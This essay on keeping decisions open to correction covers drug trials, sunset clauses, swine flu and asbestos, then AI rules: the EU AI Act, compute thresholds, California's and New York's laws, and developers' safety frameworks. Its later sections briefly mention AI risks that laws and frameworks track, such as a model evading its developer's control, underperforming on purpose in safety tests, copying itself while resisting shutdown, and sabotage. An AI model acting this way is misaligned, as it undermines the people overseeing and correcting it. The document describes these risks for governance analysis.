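Legislators and regulators have several ways to keep a decision open to correction. In *staged approval*, a product reaches a larger group of people only after it has done no harm to a smaller group. New drugs usually go to a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then a few thousand.

The number of volunteers in each stage limits how rare a side effect it can detect. If none of *n* volunteers suffers a side effect, we can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. After a trial of 3,000 people in which no one had the side effect, it could still affect up to about one person in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 volunteers. A trial also can't detect an illness that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts.

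A *review date* obliges somebody to look at a decision again. Freeman and Groom want the British discount rate reviewed at least every five years, and the government has agreed. They asked for this because the rate's growth figure of 2%, the average for 1949 to 1999, was still in use in 2026, when they judged 1.5% more realistic. The Treasury had completed a review of discounting in 2018 but kept the old figure, so a review date doesn't guarantee that anything will change. AI developers have the opposite problem when they set intervals for testing their models, since a model can change a great deal between tests.

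A *sunset clause* is stricter, because the rule expires unless legislators renew it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. By then agencies had come to rely on the powers, and few politicians wanted to be responsible for removing one before the next attack. A sunset clause can also end a rule that nearly everyone wants. The American flood insurance program runs on temporary authority, which lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, so the program couldn't sell new policies.

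A *trigger* replaces the date with an event. People agree beforehand what they will watch and what they will do when it reaches a certain level. A trigger can work without a probability, provided that people know how long the response takes. Suppose a sea wall protects a town until the sea has risen 60 cm, the sea is rising 1 cm a year, and a new wall takes 25 years to plan and build. The town has to start when the rise reaches

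60 − (25 × 1) = 35 cm

Planners can tie action to observed conditions, so they don't have to forecast the year in which those conditions will occur. Under London's plan for the Thames estuary, officials monitor the sea level and other indicators and bring work forward if the water rises faster than expected.

The calculation depends on the rate of change staying roughly the same. If the sea begins to rise 2 cm a year just as the builders start, it will reach the top of the old wall in 12.5 years, when the new one is half finished. For a hazard that can grow suddenly, the trigger has to be set so low that it may prompt action when none is needed.

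People can also choose the wrong thing to measure. In 2009, many governments had contracts for flu vaccine that took effect when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The declaration depended on how far the virus had spread, not on how ill it made people. The new virus spread worldwide but was milder than officials had feared. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one in ten people.

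Finally, whoever set the trigger or the date can move it when it becomes inconvenient, as the European Union did with its deadlines for high-risk AI systems. A delay may be justified, but a date chosen today is based on what Luhmann called the present future, meaning the future as it looks now, and the people who have to keep to that date will have newer reasons to consider.

### Forty million vaccinations and no epidemic

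In early 1976, a flu outbreak at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, killed a young soldier. Laboratories found 13 cases of a swine flu virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. Nobody knew whether the 1976 virus would spread.

David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, wrote that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter, but he gave no figure. The health secretary, David Mathews, then told the White House budget office that there "will be" a major epidemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

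Private insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, so Congress made the government liable for injuries. Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials suspended the program on 16 December, and no swine flu epidemic occurred. That season, 532 vaccinated people developed the syndrome. Some would have become ill anyway, and epidemiologists put the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases in total.

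The outcome doesn't prove that Ford was wrong to order the vaccine. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 2% and it would have killed 100,000 people. The expected loss would be

0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 deaths

so a program that prevented even a quarter of those deaths might have been worth several hundred cases of an illness from which most people recover. The better criticism comes from Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the affair for the next health secretary. They thought officials should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject it, and should have agreed what news would make them reconsider. One of the government's own advisers, Russell Alexander, had asked about stockpiling in March. Officials replied that flu could spread faster than they could deliver the doses. That was a serious worry in the spring. By October the southern hemisphere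 had been through its winter without the virus, and the program had no trigger that would make anybody act on the good news.

### A century of asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and described its sharp, jagged particles. By 1918 American and Canadian life insurers were generally declining to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a government study by Edward Merewether and Charles Price found scarred lungs in 95 of the 363 workers they examined. From 1931 Britain required factories to control the dust, but the rules left out most people who used the finished material, such as builders and insulation fitters.

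In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. Five years later, doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in people who had only lived near the mines. But British asbestos imports stayed high into the 1970s, and Britain banned the last type in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. Mesothelioma still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain.

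Asbestos disease typically appears several decades after a person breathes the dust, so discounting reduces the weight given to the deaths it causes. At a discount rate of 7%, a death 40 years away counts for about a fifteenth as much as a death today, and at 3% it counts for less than a third. In 1991 American judges threw out most of an EPA ban on asbestos, partly because the agency had discounted the lives saved over the time until exposure rather than the longer time until illness.

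A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have avoided about 34,000 of some 52,600 deaths and illnesses if it had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was already plausible, instead of in 1993.

The failure to act on asbestos was only partly a failure of precaution, though it is often described as one. After 1930 officials had a measured rate of disease, so ordinary prevention would have justified much more action than they took. Precaution in the strict sense applies to the period before 1930, and to the cancers before 1955.

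The two cases also differ in how quickly anyone could discover a mistake. The vaccine's side effect appeared within weeks, and officials stopped the vaccinations after ten weeks. Even an attentive government that waited for asbestos to cause illness would have acted decades late. Staged approval and review dates therefore suit harms that appear quickly, and the case for restricting early is stronger when harms appear slowly. Swine flu complicates this a little, because the pandemic would also have spread quickly.

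Two famous cases can't show which error is more common. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to find out for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that only four really had been, including the swine flu program. Many of the others were real hazards or remained in dispute. The low count somewhat favors precaution, but it covers only alarms that somebody had complained about. A product that a company never launched out of caution would not be on the list, and its absence may have done more harm than the vaccine did.

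## How do laws sort AI by risk?

European legislators faced Collingridge's dilemma when they began drafting a law on AI, and they chose to act early. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it doesn't require anyone to multiply the two. Legislators sorted AI into classes in advance, and a company learns its duties by finding the class its product belongs to.

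The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems, such as a hiring tool or a chatbot, mainly by their intended use. It sorts general-purpose AI models, which many different systems can run on, by how capable they are. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk for systems. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* sets out the duties at the lower levels, which cover most AI.

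| Class of system | Example | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High risk | Scoring exams | Strict duties before and after sale |
| Limited risk | Chatbots | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Nothing specific to this class |

### Banned uses

Article 5 of the Act bans practices such as manipulating people in harmful ways and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The Commission counts nine bans. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, counts ten, because it lists child sexual abuse material separately from sexual images of real people made without their consent. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual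 turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million.

Many of the bans depend on where and why somebody uses a technique. An employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside workplaces and schools, the same software is usually high-risk but legal.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), face recognition falls into three classes depending on its use. Police may not match faces in live street camera footage against a list of suspects unless an exception applies, such as a search for a missing person. If they match faces in recorded footage after a crime, the system is high-risk. A border gate that only checks whether a traveller's face matches their passport photograph is neither prohibited nor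 high-risk.

The newest bans, on AI-generated sexual images, apply from 2 December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that added them, refers to the spread of "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result of its system and it hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent them. The apps already had victims, so legislators didn't have to forecast this harm. The Act's original bans didn't cover it and so gave people no protection while the apps spread.

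### Two routes to high risk

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to check. These laws cover products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

The amending law narrowed the term "safety component". AI that only improves convenience or performance generally doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger somebody. In a lift, software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would count, but software that shortens waiting times probably wouldn't.

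The other route, under Article 6(2), depends on use. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if it matches a specific use on the list. For example, an AI system that rates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that rates only companies is not. The list also covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so the insurer that scores its customers' risk of future illness would be using a high-risk system.

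High-risk systems are legal, but the provider has duties. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The provider must also show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. Whoever uses the system has duties too, such as assigning competent people to oversee it.

Classification depends on the *intended purpose*, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives the provider a lot of control, so the European Commission tries to limit evasion. If a company presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales brochure shows a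 manager using the chatbot to choose staff.

A customer can also take on the provider's duties. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, gives the example of an organisation that builds an AI agent to sift CVs. Even if the organisation bought the underlying model from someone else, it is responsible for the resulting system because it gave the model a high-risk purpose.

### The exemption

Some software used in a high-risk area does very little. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider exempt a system on the Annex III list if it does at least one of the following:

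- performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files

Such a system is exempt on the grounds that it doesn't materially influence a decision. The provider judges for itself whether a system qualifies, but it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the classification and fine providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

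The Commission treats these four conditions as a complete list, with no separate test of how dangerous the system is. As Data Protection Report points out, a provider that meets a condition doesn't have to show that the remaining risk is small. The rule seems harsher on a provider that meets none of the conditions, which can't use the exemption even with excellent evidence that its system harms nobody.

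The exemption never covers *profiling*, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. For example, an AI system that looks for inconsistencies in an employer's past hiring decisions can qualify for the exemption if the records are anonymous. If it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made those decisions, it is profiling them and is therefore high-risk.

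### Classifying a CV tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads 500 applications for a job, scores each applicant and shows the recruiter the 20 who scored highest. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the company would classify the software as follows.

1. **Is it an AI system?** The software infers scores from the applications it receives, so it almost certainly meets the Act's definition. A simple alphabetical sort would not.
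2. **Does it do anything banned?** Scoring CVs isn't a banned practice. If the company added a feature that read applicants' emotions during video interviews, the Commission's separate guidelines on banned practices would rule that feature out.
3. **Does it belong to an Annex I product?** It isn't part of a medical device, a lift or anything similar, so the product route doesn't apply.
4. **Does Annex III list the use?** Point 4(a) covers systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates. The software does both.
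5. **Does an exemption apply?** A score is a judgement about the applicant, which is more than a procedural or preparatory task. The software also evaluates people's suitability for work from their personal data, which is profiling and would exclude the exemption anyway.

The tool is therefore high-risk, even if a recruiter reads all 500 applications and makes the final choice. The European Commission holds that human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. That position is sensible because a busy recruiter may never look below the top 20.

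Small changes to the software can change the answer. The Commission classifies several similar tools in the draft:

| What the tool does | Result |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk |
| Searches websites and produces a shortlist of candidates | High-risk |
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Confirms that an applicant belongs to a professional body | Exempt |
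| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Helps applicants improve their own CVs | Outside the listed use |

The boundary between organising CVs and ranking them is difficult to draw. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for "accountant" will expect results in some order. If the software orders them by how well they match, it has started to evaluate applicants, and the company would be unwise to rely on the exemption. The Commission's overview lists "CV-sorting software" as an example of high-risk AI without specifying what kind of sorting counts. The draft also contains a slip, describing the database as a narrow procedural task but citing the clause on preparatory tasks.

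Splitting the product in two wouldn't help. If one program extracts the information and another ranks the applicants, the Commission will assess the combination.

The draft guidelines appeared on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not yet adopted one. The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But national authorities will probably start from them, so a company that disagrees with them will need good reasons.

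### Why the dates moved

Under the original Act, the company selling the CV tool would have had to comply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, often called the Digital Omnibus, delayed the date for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the date for AI in Annex I products by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union gave two main reasons. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies could follow to meet the requirements, and member states were late in setting up authorities and inspection arrangements. Data Protection Report found in spring 2026 that only three of the standards had reached public consultation as drafts, while most were still in preparation. Without standards, a provider might know that its data had to be suitable but not what evidence would satisfy an inspector.

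The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates. Tying the duties to readiness would have prevented them from arriving before the standards. It would also have given companies that disliked the duties a reason to hope for slow progress on the standards, which they help draft.

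Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. This is prudent, but legislators have already postponed a fixed deadline once, and a company that did nothing in 2025 has benefited from waiting.

The new dates also separate older high-risk systems from newer ones. The Act applies to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A CV tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore be exempt until its design changed significantly, while an identical tool that a competitor first sold in January 2028 would have to meet all the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption probably matters less for AI than it would for products that seldom change, because software companies update their products often.

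### Who says that a use is high-risk?

Isabel Kusche, a sociologist who applies Luhmann's theory of risk, argued in 2024 that the EU AI Act states no rule for how legislators chose the high-risk uses in Annex III. She found none of them implausible, but she traced the list to political negotiation. A use is either listed or not, with no estimate of how likely or serious the harm might be.

The European Commission may add a use to the EU AI Act's high-risk list if it falls within the list's eight areas and its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already there. To add software that selects tenants, for example, the Commission would have to show that losing a flat to a faulty score is at least as bad as losing a job to one. Kusche points out that the Act provides no method for such a comparison. It lists factors to consider, including whether people can opt out and whether the outcome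 can be reversed, but doesn't specify how much weight each should have.

Kusche's deeper objection concerns what the AI Act protects. Older safety laws mostly protected health and the environment, where scientists could estimate the harm, at least in principle. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, which express a society's values. Deciding whether a system puts a value at risk already requires judging how much that value matters compared with others. This makes it very hard to keep assessment separate from management, as the National Research Council wanted.

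A hiring tool might help an employer choose better workers while rejecting people with career gaps more often, many of whom are mothers. A statistician can measure the difference in rejection rates, but whether that difference harms equality, and how much, is partly a legal and political question that more testing can't answer.

Kusche expects standards bodies to settle many such questions out of public view, although they have little experience with fundamental rights. She also doubts that the Act can create trust, because workers usually can't refuse when their employer uses AI to evaluate them, and so they face what Luhmann calls a danger.

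The best argument for the list is legal certainty. A small company can look up its product and find out whether the duties apply without estimating the probability of discrimination, and the classification is the same in every member state. If legislators had instead told each provider to estimate its own product's risk, they would have relied on the party with the most to gain from a low estimate.

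This argument answers much of Kusche's criticism of how the list came about. Ministers also used political judgement when they decided what risk to tolerate at Canvey Island, and a parliament is a better place for such decisions than a private laboratory. It doesn't answer her point about comparing new uses with old ones, because the Commission will have to do that without a vote on each item. Nor is the certainty complete. The draft guidelines on Annex III alone run to nearly 150 pages, and the exemption hands part of the decision back to the provider. (The American legal scholar Margot Kaminski has a broader worry, that treating AI as a matter of risk neglects harms that are hard to measure.)

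### Ten trillion trillion operations

A list of uses works badly for a model that has many different uses. The Act was still going through the legislature when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and public interest in such models surged. Legislators added separate rules for them late in the negotiations.

The Act puts stricter duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which is large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. These models could affect the whole EU market through their reach or their effects on public health, safety, rights or society. Developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

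Nobody can directly measure how much risk a model poses to society, so the Act uses a substitute. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate of that number, for the kind of model behind most chatbots, is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Parameters* are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and *tokens* are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

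A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

operations, which is above the line. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training text needs about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

and is below it. If the developer of the smaller model trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead, it would be just inside.

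Sorting models by the amount of computation used to train them has practical advantages. A developer knows the amount roughly before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. It is also hard to dispute, and it tends to pick out the largest and most expensive projects. Among models built in similar ways at about the same time, those trained with more computation have generally been more capable.

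But the link weakens as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the amount would halve three times. An ability that took 10^25 operations at the start would then take

10^25 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^24

operations, and a model with that ability would be far below the line.

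One example is DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Even so, the company reported results close to those of the best models of the time.

The amount of computation used to train a model also leaves out much of what happens after training. A model can often solve harder problems if its operator lets it work longer on each answer or gives it tools such as a web browser. Training computation also doesn't indicate how many people use a model, whether it refuses dangerous requests or whether anyone has connected it to a power station.

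Legislators allowed for some of these errors. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, and it can change the threshold. The 10^25 figure therefore works best as a simple way to decide which models need a closer look, not as a measure of danger.

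### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risk but does not specify how. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, explains how they can do so. The Code is voluntary, but following it gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

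That chapter requires developers to consider four risks in particular:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the developer has to define measurable *risk tiers* based on what a model can do. At least one tier must describe something the model can't yet do, so that there is always a further threshold to watch for. For cyberattacks, a developer might define a lower tier as helping a skilled person find software flaws and a higher one as breaking into a well-defended company without help.

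Developers must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier their models have already reached. If a model's risks aren't acceptable under their own criteria, they must take measures such as restricting it or delaying its release.

The tiers reflect a model's abilities much more closely than the 10^25 line does. But the developer writes the tiers, chooses the tests and sets the safety margin, subject to the Commission's supervision. Two companies could both follow the code and still put the same model in different tiers. This may be unavoidable while the tests are so new, and it lets the Commission compare several attempts. It also gives the developer, which has the most to lose from a delay, a large say in what would justify one.

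The code addresses this conflict partly through rules on who does what inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that developers must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. If the same manager is responsible for launching a model and for confirming that it is safe, the confirmation isn't very reliable. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break the Act.

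### Fifty people in a single incident

California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models define a category of extreme harm and leave out hiring tools. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall in the European class but not the Californian one. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

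SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of these ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
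- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- it evades the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a different term, "critical harm", and a threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended law closely follows California's definition, including the threshold of more than 50 people. The states still differ on some duties. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

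The words "in a single incident" mean that harms from separate incidents are not added together. If a model helps someone release a toxic gas that seriously injures 51 people, that incident is over the threshold. If the model contributes to three separate releases that injure 40 people each, none of them is over it, although 120 people are hurt. Likewise, ten cyberattacks that each cause $150 million of damage are each well below the limit, although they cost $1.5 billion in total.

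Much therefore depends on what counts as one incident. If a model carries out ten attacks in a week through the same flaw, a regulator might reasonably treat them as a single event, but the developer's lawyers would argue that they were separate.

One argument for concentrating on large events is that a narrow definition keeps a developer's staff from spending time on every minor complaint. HSE's limit for industrial disasters also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a yearly frequency, while the American laws refer only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. Two developers could agree that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping to kill 51 people and disagree about whether that risk was material.

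The definition matters most before anything has gone wrong. Under SB 53, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A plan that ignored the three smaller gas releases could comply with the law. Developers must still report some smaller harms as incidents, for instance when they lose control of a model and somebody is injured. Other laws may also cover smaller harms, so falling below the threshold doesn't make a harm legal.

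### China's five grades

China's AI Safety Governance Framework combines features that European and American laws use separately. Version 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, distinguishes risks in the technology itself, such as unreliable answers, from risks in how people use it and from wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. It also proposes five grades of risk, from low to extremely severe, based on a system's setting, capability and scale of use. The framework is guidance, so it doesn't create legal duties by itself. It provides no formula for combining the three factors, so two officials could easily give the same hospital chatbot different grades. But including scale addresses a gap in the EU's Annex III, which puts a CV tool that ranks 50 applicants a year in the same class as one that ranks 50 million.

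## How do AI developers set capability thresholds, and what happened when models reached them?

The European Code of Practice asks developers to write their own risk tiers, which some had already been doing for years. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is now in its third version. All three companies describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and what they will do when a model acquires them. In 2026 OpenAI decided that one of its models had reached the highest level in its framework.

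### Ability as a stand-in for harm

A *capability threshold* describes abilities that trigger safeguards under a developer's framework when a model has them. A developer can't use past cases to estimate how often its next model will help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that some safeguards have to guard against harms "that have never been realized". But the developer can give the model the problems that a weapon-maker would have to solve and ask specialists to mark the answers.

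Ability is only one of the things that have to come together before anyone is hurt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone tries to misuse a model this way in a given year, a 5% chance that they get past its safeguards, and a 20% chance that the model's help then makes the difference. The chance of harm is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. If the model can't help at all, the last figure is zero, and so is the result, whatever its users want and however weak the safeguards are. This makes ability a good place to start. A developer can also test it before release, when nobody yet knows who the users will be.

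The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, since a model that could help with a weapon may never do so. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had so far been confident its models were safe to release because of the models' limitations. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to rely on the other two figures, which are harder to know.

Thresholds of this kind also suit some harms better than others. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend setting them in advance for harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse. For harms that happen often and spread fast, they prioritize a prompt response. A company can learn from early cases of AI-assisted fraud, but waiting to learn from outbreaks of engineered disease would be too dangerous.

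### OpenAI's two levels

The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, sets five criteria for deciding which abilities to track. The risk that an ability creates must be:

- plausible, so that someone can describe how the ability would lead to the harm
- measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for harm
- severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage
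- net new, meaning that nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right

OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher than California's. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for damage. OpenAI addresses smaller harms through its other safety work.

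The fixed date in the fourth criterion is a sensible precaution. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, each small step could look harmless even if the total increase was large. For example, if four models in a row were each 30% more helpful to an attacker than the one before, the last would be nearly three times (1.3^4) as helpful as the model that preceded all four.

Three areas meet all the criteria, and OpenAI calls them *tracked categories*. OpenAI defines a High and a Critical level for each, roughly as follows.

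| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
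| AI self-improvement | Helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Automates AI research fully, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI classifies a model as High if it makes an existing kind of harm more likely, and as Critical if it makes an unprecedented kind possible. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because employees or the model itself could cause harm before customers have access. If OpenAI hasn't yet specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, its framework requires it to "halt further development".

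Measurability is the most awkward of the five criteria. OpenAI doesn't track even a plausible and terrible harm if nobody has a good test for the ability behind it. It puts some of these abilities in *research categories*, such as a model acting for long periods without human direction, underperforming on purpose in safety tests, or copying itself while resisting shutdown. OpenAI promises to study these abilities and develop tests for them. This approach lets OpenAI be honest about what it can measure, but it also makes the strictness of the response depend partly on how advanced the science of testing is.

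OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the results with scores chosen beforehand. If the results leave doubt, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them. Because a score alone doesn't determine the decision, the threshold is more like HSE's descriptions of good practice than the 1% flood.

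*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the website ailabwatch, calls this version better organised than the first but still too vague. It argues that the framework falls short of a real commitment because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase as open to dispute as "material" in California's law.

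### Persuasion and the rivals' clause

The first version of OpenAI's framework also covered persuasion. OpenAI removed that category in 2025, explaining that the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures that remained, including limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning and lobbying.

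The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because society's need to respond doesn't excuse OpenAI from responding too. He quoted the old Critical level, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could do severe harm, so his objection is a good one for that level, though it is weaker for a model that only writes slightly better campaign leaflets.

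Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice to OpenAI on manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI has since had to address manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties, whose definitions of catastrophic risk may differ from those in the Preparedness Framework.

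OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

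The argument for the clause is that one developer's safeguards do little good if another developer offers the same capability without them. The clause's conditions are better than none, particularly the requirement to announce the change, because outsiders can then dispute the reasons. But the least careful developer still sets the minimum. If that developer's safeguards stop hardly anyone, OpenAI could relax its own a great deal and remain "more protective", as long as it judged the extra risk small. Ten companies could each make that judgement in turn, and the small risks could add up.

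### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*, the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody acts to reduce it. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a *safety case*, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before releasing the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it now also reviews a safety case before using them widely inside the company. Flynn and colleagues explain that such models can be dangerous both when people misuse them and when they act without direction.

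In April 2026, Google DeepMind added *tracked capability levels* in some areas, to spot less extreme risks sooner. A year earlier, OpenAI had dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its decisions. Both choices can be right, because an early level is useful only if the developer responds when a model reaches it, for example by testing more often.

Anthropic used to tie its thresholds to fixed sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Its policy changed substantially with version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July update of that version, lists these thresholds:

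- significant help for people with basic training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- enough access and autonomy inside an important organisation to make disastrous sabotage plausible
- automation of research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, with tests for now covering only AI research

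For each threshold, Anthropic publishes both what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. If models can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic thinks every leading developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects, thorough records of its AI development and reports with outside review, but it declines to promise that it will always meet the industry standard on its own.

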